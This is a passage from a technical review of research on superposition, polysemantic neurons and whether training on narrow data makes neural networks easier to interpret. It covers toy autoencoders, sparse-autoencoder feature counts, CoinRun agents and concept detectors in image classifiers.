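Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained only on Java functions. Simplified versions of the models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was especially large when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on such names to 75 per cent for Java and to as little as 61 per cent for the other languages. But there was no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting than those in training.

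This may be because a feature can matter little on familiar inputs but be essential on new ones. A method that keeps only the strongest patterns in the training data will discard such a feature. Friedman and colleagues show that an explanation of a narrow model can be accurate throughout the model's training domain and still fail outside it. They used PCA-like methods and clustering on small models, so their results do not show how well a sparse autoencoder would do.

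A monitor that reads correlated features could also miss a dangerous topic mentioned in an unusual context. Prieto and colleagues' network, for example, reconstructed "Beatles" well only when related words were present. Prieto and colleagues note that interference becomes less helpful when the correlations in new text differ from those in training. Training on a narrow domain doesn't remove this problem, because the domain has correlations of its own.

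Less crowding may still make a network harder to attack. Elhage and colleagues tested their toy networks with the most harmful input changes they could make, limited to a tenth of the average input's size. As superposition increased, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Narrow training could reduce this vulnerability if it lowers that number. But Elhage and colleagues hesitate to say how much superposition contributes to such attacks on real models, since there are good explanations that don't involve it.

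The operator of a narrow model could also refuse inputs from outside its domain. There is some evidence that this is feasible, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could tell their four collections of text apart with high accuracy from BERT's activations. But text from an unknown source is harder to recognize, and an attacker could disguise a request as an ordinary one. The operator of a general model could use the same filter and analyse only the inputs that pass. If the filter failed, the general model would still have all its abilities outside the domain, which a model trained only on that domain might never have learned.

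## Trained networks in which width or task difficulty was varied

A developer who trains a model only on letters about dogs could also give a layer more neurons than the data have features. Superposition would then be unnecessary, and step 3 of the argument predicts that most of the layer's neurons would have a single meaning. Experiments on networks of different widths show that extra neurons help keep features separate, but that neurons can mix features even when the layer has enough dimensions for all of them.

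### Shared neurons in a layer with room to spare

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, use the name incidental polysemanticity for mixing that occurs even when m is at least n, because it arises by chance and the network doesn't need it to reach a low loss. A research post by the same group, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works through the mechanism in an autoencoder like that of Elhage and colleagues. The autoencoder has no biases, each input contains exactly one feature, and training adds a penalty on the hidden activations. The loss for feature i is

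(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |Wₖᵢ|

The first two terms are feature benefit and interference, as before. In the third, Wₖᵢ is the weight between feature i and neuron k, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

Before training, the dog feature has a random weight on every neuron. Feature benefit makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount, so weights above a threshold grow and the others shrink. The threshold is proportional to λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²), so it rises fivefold as the squared length of the dog direction goes from 0.5 to 0.9. More and more weights fall below it, until only the neuron that started with the largest weight represents the dog feature.

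The parking feature has its largest weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the final ReLU removes the negative interference. The loss then doesn't penalize the overlap, so the neuron keeps both features even though other neurons are free.

Each pair of features therefore has a probability of 1/(2m) of ending up on one neuron. With n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the expected number of mixed neurons is about n²/(4m). The researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the results fitted this formula fairly well. It predicts:

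| Neurons, m | Mixed neurons | Features that share a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12.5% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 3% |

Longer training wouldn't separate these features, unlike those in Bal's undertrained networks with n = m.

For the domain of dogs, which has 1,000 features, the formula gives about 63 mixed neurons in a layer of 4,000. The layer would need 250,000 neurons for the expected number to fall to one. The fraction of features that share a neuron is n/(2m), so halving the number of features lowers it as much as doubling the width. By this account, a model of a narrow domain with ample width should have mostly clean neurons, but an auditor couldn't assume that any particular neuron was clean.

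In this toy model, the auditor could still tell the two features on a neuron apart, because one makes its activation positive and the other negative. A ReLU in the hidden layer would remove the negative activations. But the researchers point out that sharing can also be harmless when two features never occur in the same context and the rest of the input shows which one is present, and in that case looking at the sign wouldn't help.

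A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on giving the network one feature at a time. If the features "dog" and "parking" sometimes appeared together, they would cancel on their shared neuron, and the resulting error would push them apart. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that someone should test how the frequency of such inputs affects the result.

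If the commenter is right, narrow training has a further advantage. In the example of a corpus cut from a hundred domains to one, two given dog features occur together in about one letter in 260,000 before the cut and one in 2,600 after it. The narrow network would therefore get a hundred times as many training examples that could reveal that two features share a neuron.

Few developers train networks with a penalty on activations, but Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity. According to *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, training a network to cope with noise has the same effect as adding loss terms that make its neurons respond to few inputs, which may explain this finding.

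Since chance at the start of training causes neurons to mix features, developers may be able to reduce the mixing without changing the data or the width. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), networks that started with negative biases ended up with more monosemantic neurons, usually without performing significantly worse. Once the neurons outnumbered the features, adding more neurons hardly lowered the loss but did increase the number of monosemantic neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests splitting a mixed neuron into two slightly different copies and resuming training, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

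### Width and interference

When features greatly outnumber dimensions, width has a strong effect on interference. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) measured this effect in a version of the autoencoder with n = 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. Inputs contained one active feature on average. The probability that a feature was active fell with its rank i as 1/i^α, so when α is large, a few features account for most of what appears in the data.

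Liu and colleagues controlled superposition with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. With strong weight decay, a network of width m stored roughly the m most frequent features and dropped the rest. With weak weight decay, or with a reversed version that pulls the length of each direction towards 1, the network represented nearly all 1,000 features. On the same data, a network of width 100 could therefore have about one feature per dimension or almost ten.

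Width affects the loss differently in these two cases. If the network drops features, its loss is roughly proportional to the total frequency of the dropped ones. For α above 1 and n much larger than m, this total falls as 1/m^(α−1), so doubling the width at α = 1.2 would reduce the loss by only 13 per cent.

If the network represents nearly every feature, the loss comes from overlaps between the features' vectors. When only feature j is active, the output for feature i picks up an error of about Wᵢ·Wⱼ. However many features there are, the squared overlap averages about 1/m, where m is the layer's width. Doubling the width therefore halves the loss. How often the features occur also makes little difference. In a very crowded layer, doubling the width would reduce interference more than halving the number of features in the data would, unless the halving brought that number close to m.

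The 1/m rule fails when α is large. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network then spreads the most frequent features, about m²/2 of them, so evenly that they add little to the loss. Most of the loss comes from the remaining features, whose total frequency falls as 1/m^(2(α−1)). The trained networks came close to this prediction. At α = 2, doubling the width would cut the loss to a quarter.

Liu and colleagues say that some specialized tasks may have feature frequencies this uneven, though ordinary language does not. Each added dimension could lower the loss more for a model of such a task than for a general model. They did not test this on a real domain, and a lower loss wouldn't by itself make the neurons easier to label.

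### Tokens as features

Liu and colleagues then looked for the 1/m rule in four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the loss as

L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part that doesn't depend on the model's size, such as the unpredictability of language itself. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47 per cent of the first part. From published results on the Chinchilla models, they inferred a similar exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

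To connect this fit with superposition, they treated the tokens in each model's vocabulary as its features. The last layer of a language model, the language model head, has one row of weights for each token, so they could count the rows and measure their overlaps without a sparse autoencoder. The models had more tokens than dimensions, and the average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, as the toy model predicts.

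Such a list exists only for the output layer. The inner layers also represent properties such as "this text is in French", which have no row in the head. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis does not measure the inner layers. Liu and colleagues themselves call the use of tokens as features naive and suggest that language may contain many more independent things than a vocabulary has tokens.

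The loss also depends on the inner layers, which process the text before the head predicts a token. Wider language models usually have more layers too, so an exponent near 1 can't show how much of the improvement comes from reduced overlap.

Counting each vocabulary token as a feature would be especially misleading when comparing a narrow model with a broad one. Engineers usually fix the vocabulary before training. If they kept the same vocabulary but cut the corpus to letters about dogs, n would stay the same no matter how many topics they removed.

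### Counting effective features

To compare the inner layers of different networks, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate a number of "effective features" with a sparse autoencoder. They add up how strongly each of its directions is active over many inputs and divide by the total for all directions. If direction i has the share pᵢ, the number of effective features is

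F = e^H, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the activity is spread. Four equally active directions give F = 4. If one direction has 70 per cent of the activity and the other three have 10 per cent each, F is 2.6. Dividing F by m gives a measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than dimensions.

The researchers checked the method on 100 toy autoencoders with 20 features and 5 dimensions, and its results had a correlation of 0.94 with superposition calculated from the weights. On a small trained network, the count stopped growing as they enlarged the sparse autoencoder's dictionary, but only if they penalized activity strongly enough. With a weak penalty it kept growing, probably because the autoencoder was splitting features.

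Rare features add little to F, and F depends on the test inputs. In the hundred-domain example, the broad network has 100,000 equally common features in 500 dimensions. A perfect sparse autoencoder would give it 200 effective features per dimension on mixed letters, but only 2 on letters about dogs. The network trained only on dogs would also score 2. Testing each network on its own training data would therefore show a hundredfold difference, while testing both on dog letters would show none. Bereska and colleagues accordingly recommend using the measure for comparisons under identical conditions rather than as a literal count.

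Their results for Pythia-70M, a small language model, show that the training data and the width don't determine F. All its layers learned from the same text and have 512-dimensional outputs, but their numbers of effective features differed greatly. The attention layers, which move information between tokens, had the fewest. For the layer with the most, the researchers give two figures, 5,600 and about 10,000, or about 11 and 20 effective features per dimension.

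The number of effective features can also change during training while the data and width stay fixed. In one run, a network learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. It first memorized its training examples, and the number of effective features dropped sharply when it later learned a general rule.

Bereska and colleagues found no superposition at any width in transformers that performed one of two narrow tasks, reversing or sorting sequences of up to five symbols. Some of the transformers had learned their task, and others had weights compiled from a human-written program. The researchers forced the networks' activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. The networks used about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. Below these widths, they lost some features and then failed at the task, rather than packing the features more tightly.

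A likely reason is that these tasks need the same features on almost every input, and common features don't share dimensions in the toy models. This suggests that some narrow models will have little superposition because their features are dense, even if they have as many features as they can hold. But both tasks are tiny, and a model trained on letters about dogs would still have many rare features.

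Bereska and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the number of effective features by up to half in small networks with 16 to 128 neurons. The reductions were sharpest in the narrowest networks. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, had connected dropout with polysemantic neurons, since such noise can lead a network to store each feature redundantly in several neurons.

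Bereska and colleagues suggest that these extra copies use up capacity, leaving room for fewer features. If so, a network trained with dropout can have both fewer features and more mixed neurons. Step 3 of the argument, that less superposition means cleaner neurons, would then fail for a reason unrelated to the data.

### Classes, width and adversarial training

Bereska and colleagues also varied task difficulty and network capacity together. They trained image classifiers on 2, 3, 5 or 10 classes of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and on photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals (CIFAR-10). They studied how the number of effective features is affected by adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small changes designed to make it fail.

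Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such changes. If so, adversarial training should reduce superposition. For each network, Bereska and colleagues calculated a slope, which is the change in F per unit of attack strength, relative to F without adversarial training. A positive slope means that adversarial training added features.

| What changed | Range | Effect on the slope |
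|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 2, 3, 5 and 10, scored as 1 to 4 | −0.745 ± 0.122 per step |
| Width of single-layer networks | 8 to 512 neurons, or 8 to 64 image filters | +0.220 ± 0.037 per unit of log width |
| Width of ResNet-18, a deeper network | a quarter to twice the usual width | +31.0 ± 2.0 per unit of log width |

At an attack strength of 0.3, the highest used on digits and clothing, each step up in the number of classes lowered the feature count by about 22 per cent of its original value, compared with the step below. The slopes for ResNet-18 look huge because they are measured per unit of attack strength, and a whole unit is far outside the tested range. Its late layers gained at most four times their original number of features.

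Adversarial training increased the number of effective features by up to 100 per cent in networks trained on two classes and reduced it by up to 60 per cent in networks trained on ten. The narrowest single-layer networks lost features on every task, and the widest gained them even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when capacity is scarce. They call these the abundance and scarcity regimes.

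There were exceptions. In some networks, moderate adversarial training added features and stronger adversarial training removed them, and two-class networks occasionally had fewer features than three-class ones. The researchers have no explanation for either.

A model with ample width for a narrow task would be in the abundance regime. Making it more robust might give an auditor more features to examine. The number of features a network uses therefore depends on how difficult its task is relative to its capacity, which fits the general idea behind step 2. But the same narrow task can lead to more features or fewer, depending on the width and the training method.

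These results don't show whether a network trained on two classes has fewer features than one trained on ten, because the researchers divided each adversarially trained network's feature count by that of the same kind of network without adversarial training. Suppose adversarial training raises the count from 50 to 100 with two classes and lowers it from 400 to 160 with ten. The ratios are 2 and 0.4, but they would be the same if the count had gone from 400 to 800 with two classes and from 50 to 20 with ten.

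### Breadth at a fixed width

A direct test would train networks of the same width on the same number of examples from one, ten or a hundred domains, wait until each had learned its rare features, and compare them on the same inputs. No such test seems to have been published for text or pictures. The closest known experiment used a game-playing agent, but several other studies are similar in some respects.

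Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained networks with 4,096 neurons on artificial data that fell into clusters. Each cluster had its own rule for the correct output, so one can think of the clusters as small domains. The researchers first picked out specialized neurons, whose weights matched the position and rule of one cluster. They then measured what fraction of each neuron's activity, in squared activations, came from that cluster. The table gives the average fraction for four activation functions:

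| Activation function | 25 clusters | 50 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.654 | 0.969 |
| GELU | 0.442 | 0.660 |
| ReGLU | 0.945 | 0.985 |
| SwiGLU | 0.665 | 0.655 |

The specialized neurons were cleaner with 50 clusters than with 25 for three of the four functions. For ReLU, they also made up a larger share of the active neurons, 22 per cent compared with 16. The argument from narrow data implies the opposite, but we can't tell how much of the difference came from the number of clusters, because the two datasets also differed in other ways. The first had 60 input numbers, and the clusters' positions and rules were at right angles, while the second had 40, and the positions and rules could overlap.

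The comparison between activation functions is fairer, because each column uses the same data and width. With 25 clusters, replacing GELU with ReGLU raised the average from 0.44 to 0.95. Changing the architecture may therefore make neurons much easier to read, even if the training data stays the same.

Abedsoltan and colleagues also trained networks on 1, 2 and 10 clusters, but they did not report how monosemantic the neurons were. With one cluster, the monosemanticity score would be meaningless, because all of a neuron's activity comes from that cluster and so every neuron scores 1. Any test of narrow training that measures whether neurons respond to a single domain has the same flaw. In a model trained only on letters about dogs, a neuron can respond only to those letters, however many dog features it mixes.

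*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) compared single units in image classifiers with a large set of images in which people had labeled objects, parts, textures and other concepts. The number of units that matched a concept varied widely with both the architecture and the training set. The training sets included ImageNet, which contains pictures of objects, and Places, which contains scenes. The two sets differ in subject as well as breadth, and the method can recognize only the labeled concepts.

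Other researchers have changed the width and kept the number of classes fixed. In a control experiment described by Shi and colleagues, small networks had exactly as many dimensions as classes. The class directions settled at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. This shows that the ratio of classes to dimensions matters in such networks, but reducing the number of classes in the data might not have the same effect as adding dimensions.

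### Competing explanations of mixed neurons

How much narrow training would help depends on why neurons mix features. If they do so because there are more features than dimensions, narrowing the data helps once the remaining features fit. Narrowing should also reduce chance collisions, in proportion to n/m. It wouldn't undo a rotation of the feature directions away from the neurons or stop dropout from spreading each feature over several neurons.

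Some neurons may seem to mix features only because words have several senses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of superposition confuse a neuron that responds to unrelated features with one that responds to a single word with several senses. A neuron for the word "bark" would seem to mix dogs and trees. In a corpus of letters about dogs, it would seem to have one meaning, although it still responded to the same word. Part of any improvement a researcher saw after narrowing the text could therefore come from words appearing in fewer senses.

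More than one of these causes may contribute to the mixture of features in a single neuron. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much scarcity, rotation and training noise each contribute to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

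## A game-playing agent trained on few or many levels

In 2020, a team led by Jacob Hilton found that agents trained on only a few levels of a video game had features that were much harder to interpret than those of agents trained on many levels. This is the reverse of the prediction from the argument from narrow data, that less varied training data will make a network easier to read.

The team included Chris Olah, who later co-wrote the toy-model paper with Elhage and colleagues. To explain the result, the team proposed that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level. They called this the diversity hypothesis. In a video game, the levels of abstraction run from patches of color, through objects such as coins, to the rules of play.

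The "only if" half assumes that people can interpret only general features. A network trained on few situations can memorize them without learning general features. The team did not mean the "if" half strictly, because varied data will not produce a feature that the task doesn't require.

### The game and the agent

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, CoinRun, to test how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching saws, enemies or lava. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so researchers can train an agent on exactly 100 levels or on 100,000.

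Hilton's agent was a network with five convolutional layers, which detect the same patterns at every position in an image, followed by three ordinary layers. It received one picture of 64 by 64 pixels at a time and had no memory of earlier ones. For each picture, it computed a probability for each action, along with a value, which estimated its chance of reaching the coin. After about 2 billion time steps of training on freshly generated levels, it failed about one level in 200.

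To find the agent's features, the researchers measured how much each part of the third convolutional layer contributed to the value. They then reduced these contributions to a few directions, most of them close to a single channel, the convolutional counterpart of a neuron. They labeled each direction by looking at the game scenes that activated it most. Some responded to coins, others to saws or to enemies moving left.

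They checked the label "saw" by editing the network's weights so that later layers ignored that direction. The agent then lost 12.76 per cent of levels to saws, up from 0.37 per cent, while its other failures hardly changed. But when the team made the saws invisible, the original agent lost 32 per cent of levels to them. The network therefore had other ways of detecting saws that the analysis had missed, so the researchers' list of features was incomplete even for this readable agent.

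### From 100 levels to 100,000

The team then trained two agents on each of seven fixed sets of levels. Two researchers independently rated eight features of each agent on whether the feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. A background object, for example, should have no effect. The table averages the results on unseen levels over the two agents, and the ratings over all four combinations of agent and researcher.

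| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4% and 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6% and 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10% and 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24% and 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54% and 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75% and 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70% and 96% |

The agents trained on 100 levels completed almost all of those levels but only 63 per cent of new ones. As one of these agents moved through a familiar level, its value estimate rose smoothly, which suggests that the agent had memorized how many time steps remained. Its features responded mainly to irrelevant objects in the background.

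The ratings were noisy. One researcher judged 53 per cent of a 100-level agent's features interpretable, while the other judged only 9 per cent of them interpretable. Without the higher rating, the average at 100 levels would also be 9 per cent, so the apparent decline between 100 and 1,000 levels probably means little. The rise after 1,000 levels is much larger than the disagreements between the researchers.

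Readable features also required more training levels than good play did. Agents trained on 3,000 levels completed 90 per cent of unseen levels, but the researchers could interpret only about a third of the agents' features. Good performance on new inputs is therefore weak evidence that an auditor will understand a network.

The team called these results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven. Nobody told the researchers how many levels an agent had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from how smoothly the value rose, so a researcher who expected a memorizing agent to be unreadable might have rated it more harshly. The team also stopped collecting ratings once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it.

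The team also did not measure superposition. The ratings cover only the eight features that contributed most to the value, so they cannot show how many features the layer stored or how much those features overlapped. The experiment contradicts the conclusion of the argument from narrow data but does not show which step of the argument is wrong.

### Training examples stored as features

A toy model suggests why an agent trained on few levels might be hard to read. Elhage and colleagues trained their autoencoder on an endless supply of fresh examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of T examples. Their data had n = 10,000 equally important features, each present with probability p = 0.001, and the hidden layer had only m = 2 dimensions. Each example had ten active features on average,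 and they rescaled every example to length 1.

When T was small, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the activations for the training examples were evenly spaced around a circle. The network had stored each example as if it were a feature.

A short calculation shows how this can work. Only about 1 per cent of pairs of examples share a feature, so suppose that none do. The network can then place T examples evenly around a circle of radius r. When it receives one of them, the reading for that example is r², and the reading for each of its two neighbors is r² cos(2π/T). Each feature belongs to one example at most, so the network can choose each feature's bias to cancel the neighbors' reading exactly. The ReLU removes the remaining, more negative readings. The reconstruction is perfect if

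r² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/T)).

For five examples, r is 1.20, the length of the feature directions in the earlier pentagon. It rises to 6.8 for 30 examples and 22.5 for 100. With unlimited numerical precision, a network could memorize any number of such examples this way, but more examples would require larger weights.

Memorization of this kind doesn't help with new inputs. A hundred training examples contain fewer than 1,000 of the 10,000 features, so on average a new input has only about one active feature that appeared in training.

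With a large T, the network stored five features as a pentagon and barely represented the other 9,995. In the original runs, this began at about 5,000 examples. Between roughly 700 and 5,000 examples, neither the features nor the examples formed a clean pattern, and the loss on new inputs rose before falling again, which is called double descent. The rise was larger when training lasted longer and disappeared under strong weight decay.

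Two outside researchers repeated the work, and their comments appear with the paper. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features and also found double descent. Adam Jermyn found the same three stages, but the middle stage ran from about 100 to 20,000 examples, and nobody could explain the difference.

Jermyn also found that changing p shifted the point at which a network starts learning features, but changing the weight decay did not. Networks with different values of p all began to learn features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set, that is, when T was about 10/p. This rule fitted less well when the layer had more dimensions.

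An agent trained on 100 levels might similarly store facts about particular levels, such as how far a certain background is from the coin. Such a fact is useful only if the level will come up again. Researchers looking for saws and enemies would then see no clear pattern, as Henighan and colleagues found when they plotted the feature directions. This would explain the agent's attention to background objects, but nobody has shown that it stores levels in this way.

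The toy model no longer looks muddled when one plots the training examples, so a memorizing network may be readable to someone who has its training data. Olah tried this on a small classifier of handwritten digits with 512 hidden neurons. He measured how close each training image came to having a direction in the hidden layer to itself. A few images scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones, and these tended to be odd-looking digits that the network may have memorized as special cases.

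### Breadth and the number of examples

CoinRun is a narrow game, and the agents trained on 100 levels saw the same kinds of saws, boxes and enemies as those trained on 100,000, but in fewer arrangements. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about scarce data than about narrow domains.

The same effect appears with pictures of faces. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to remove noise from such pictures. When trained on five faces, the network stored whole training images in individual neurons, but when it was trained on 10,000, the neurons' weights captured patterns common to many faces, although the domain was just as narrow.

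The hundred-domain example shows how the two kinds of reduction differ. Suppose the council has a million letters, 10,000 of them about dogs. Each letter still has 20 active features from the 1,000 in its own domain.

| Training set | Letters | Features in its domains | Average appearances of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 domains | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 200 |
| Dogs only | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
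| All 100 domains, thinned | 10,000 | 100,000 | 2 |
| Dogs only, thinned | 100 | 1,000 | 2 |

Deleting the other 99 domains removes no letters about dogs, so each dog feature still appears 200 times. By Jermyn's rule of thumb, a network could learn the features from either of the first two sets but would tend to memorize the letters in the other two. If the council can use only 10,000 letters, a narrow set has 100 times as many examples of each feature as a broad one, so narrowing could make the network more likely to learn general features.

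Letters count as separate examples here only if they differ, so ten thousand copies of one dog letter count as one example. Similarly, an agent can see millions of pictures from 100 levels, but most are nearly the same as others from the same level.

Whether a network memorizes also depends on its size. Zhang and colleagues prove that their network has a memorizing solution when it has at least as many neurons as examples and the examples are sufficiently distinct. Their corresponding result for learning general patterns assumes far fewer neurons than examples. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in larger image generators, where models with more parameters need more training data before they stop memorizing. Experiments by Lecomte and colleagues showed that extra width reduces chance collisions between features. But a network that is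 wide relative to a small, narrow dataset may memorize its examples.

Memorizing examples can even make a network's neurons look easier to interpret. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, a memorized image activates almost exactly one neuron, which responds to little else. That neuron is monosemantic, but it represents a single training image. A general pattern is spread over a group of neurons, and the theory allows any rotation within the group, so the individual neurons need not have clear meanings. A network that memorizes could therefore score higher on a simple count of monosemantic neurons than one that learns general patterns.

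Concentrated activity on a few neurons does help an auditor detect memorization. Zhang and colleagues scored images by how unevenly they activated a layer in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The score ranked a memorized image above a newly composed one 98.7 per cent of the time.

### Repeated training data

A developer with a narrow corpus often has less text and may go through it many times. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained language models on mostly unique text plus a small part that they repeated. In one case, repeating 0.1 per cent of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform about as well as a model half its size. Repeating the text only a few times or very many times did little harm. The damage peaked in between, where the model could memorize the repeated text but probably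 used much of its capacity to do so.

Repetition especially harmed induction heads, the parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Interpretability researchers understand these heads unusually well. When 3 per cent of the training text was repeats, in the worst cases models copied text only as well as models a third of their size, while their general performance fell by the equivalent of at most a 15 per cent reduction in size.

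A network can also store memorized examples in place of general features. Jermyn gave the toy autoencoder 30,000 examples and included one of them five times. The network stored that example in place of one of its usual five features. When he repeated more than five examples, the network stored five of them and none of the features. A network trained on a large but narrow corpus, with many near-copies of the same document, might therefore store fewer general features.

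These experiments repeated only part of the data. A model that sees every document in a narrow corpus equally often might behave differently.

### Variety at each level of abstraction

A shortage of training data cannot explain everything that Hilton's team found. Even in the agent trained on freshly generated levels, the team could interpret few features outside the third convolutional layer. That layer located objects, whose arrangement in CoinRun varies from level to level. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorized the color combinations that distinguish them. The rules are simple and fixed, and the later layers mixed combinations of objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

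This pattern fits the diversity hypothesis and suggests that a narrow domain can itself make a network harder to read. More levels won't add visual variety that the game lacks. Similarly, if every letter about dogs arrived on the same printed form, a network might recognize complaints by their position on the form, however many letters it was trained on.

The superposition argument seems to predict the opposite for the early layers, since a handful of visual patterns should be easy to store separately. Perhaps the network did store them separately. A channel that detects one arrangement of colored pixels has a single meaning, but a person may not recognize that arrangement. The argument would then fail at step 4, which assumes that people can interpret a neuron with a single meaning.

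The design of the network may also explain part of the pattern. The team started with 12 convolutional layers, several of which identified objects and mixed those features with less readable ones. Reducing the number of convolutional layers to five concentrated the object features in one layer. The data hadn't changed, so the variety of the game alone cannot determine which layers are readable.

In another test, the researchers tried to generate pictures that would strongly activate a chosen channel. This works well for classifiers trained on ImageNet's photographs, but for the CoinRun agent it mostly produced clouds of color. They then retrained the agent with randomly generated characters and objects, and tried adding noise to the images, but neither helped. They suggested that variety matters only in relation to the task, because an agent can still win the game by recognizing small groups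 of pixels.

A lack of variety can also make a plausible label wrong. In CoinRun, the coin always appears at the end of the level, near a long wall. In a later experiment, an agent tested on levels unlike those in training behaved as though its goal was to reach the end of the level rather than the coin. An auditor who watched the agent only on the training levels could not have told which goal it had.

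### Later evidence from CoinRun and photographs

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with different numbers of levels, but Filan's *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024) provides some evidence against the "if" half of the hypothesis. He trained networks to predict the reward in CoinRun from two successive pictures, using about a million pairs from 9,925 games. On held-out pairs, the networks' error was about 0.04, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average.

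Filan could not find a clear feature for reaching the coin. Pictures of random noise often got as high a predicted reward as the coin. When he edited pictures so that the character jumped up to a coin above it, one network's average prediction fell from 9.7 to 0.15, although the correct answer was still 10. He also tried to read the distance to the coin from the network's layers with linear decoders, but even the best decoder was imprecise.

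Filan's training set contained about as many games as Hilton's team had levels when it judged 68 per cent of features interpretable. The comparison is loose because Filan used a much larger network, and predicting a reward may not require a network to locate saws or enemies. He also relied partly on generated pictures, which had already failed on Hilton's readable agent.

In a broader test, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine image classifiers using more than 130,000 answers from online participants. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. When the examples were natural images, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for all the models, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

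Some models had trained on about 1 million images from ImageNet and others on 400 million images from the web. Training on the larger and presumably more varied collection did not make units easier to interpret, or noticeably harder. The diversity hypothesis might suggest they would be easier, while the argument from narrow data would suggest they would be harder. ImageNet may already be varied enough that more variety makes little difference. The models also learned different tasks from the two collections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images.

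Larger models were not easier to interpret either, although Zimmermann and colleagues had thought that extra units might reduce the need for superposition. Their main test used the images that activated each unit most and least, which can make a polysemantic unit seem to respond to only one feature. Participants did much worse with less extreme images.

### Concept detectors in image classifiers

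*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compares single units with labeled images, without needing people to rate each unit. The researchers used images in which people had marked the location of 1,197 concepts. For each unit, they found the image areas where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent and compared them with the areas marked for each concept. The score was the area they shared divided by the total area they covered. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this score was above 0.04. The researchers rated each layer by counting the different concepts its units detected.

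Networks trained to recognize scenes had more such detectors than networks trained to recognize objects:

| Training set | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects) | 1.2 million | 1,000 |
| Places205 (scenes) | 2.4 million | 205 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 1.6 million | 365 |

The sets with fewer classes therefore produced more readable units. Bau and colleagues suggest that this is because a scene contains several objects, so a network benefits from detecting many of them. A kitchen, for example, has a stove, a sink and cupboards. The number of classes is a poor measure of breadth here, because recognizing 205 kinds of scene may require more features than recognizing 1,000 kinds of object.

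The training task also mattered. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by putting the pieces of a picture in order, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that learned to add color to gray images had almost no color detectors, because its inputs contained no color. These results support the diversity hypothesis's condition that a feature must be useful for the task.

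The method could undercount the readable units of a narrow model. Its list of concepts is broad but fairly coarse, and several units that detect the same concept add only one to the total. If a network trained on dogs had separate detectors for 40 breeds, they might all match "dog" and count as one concept. A layer with a higher total may therefore cover more subjects without having a larger share of readable units.

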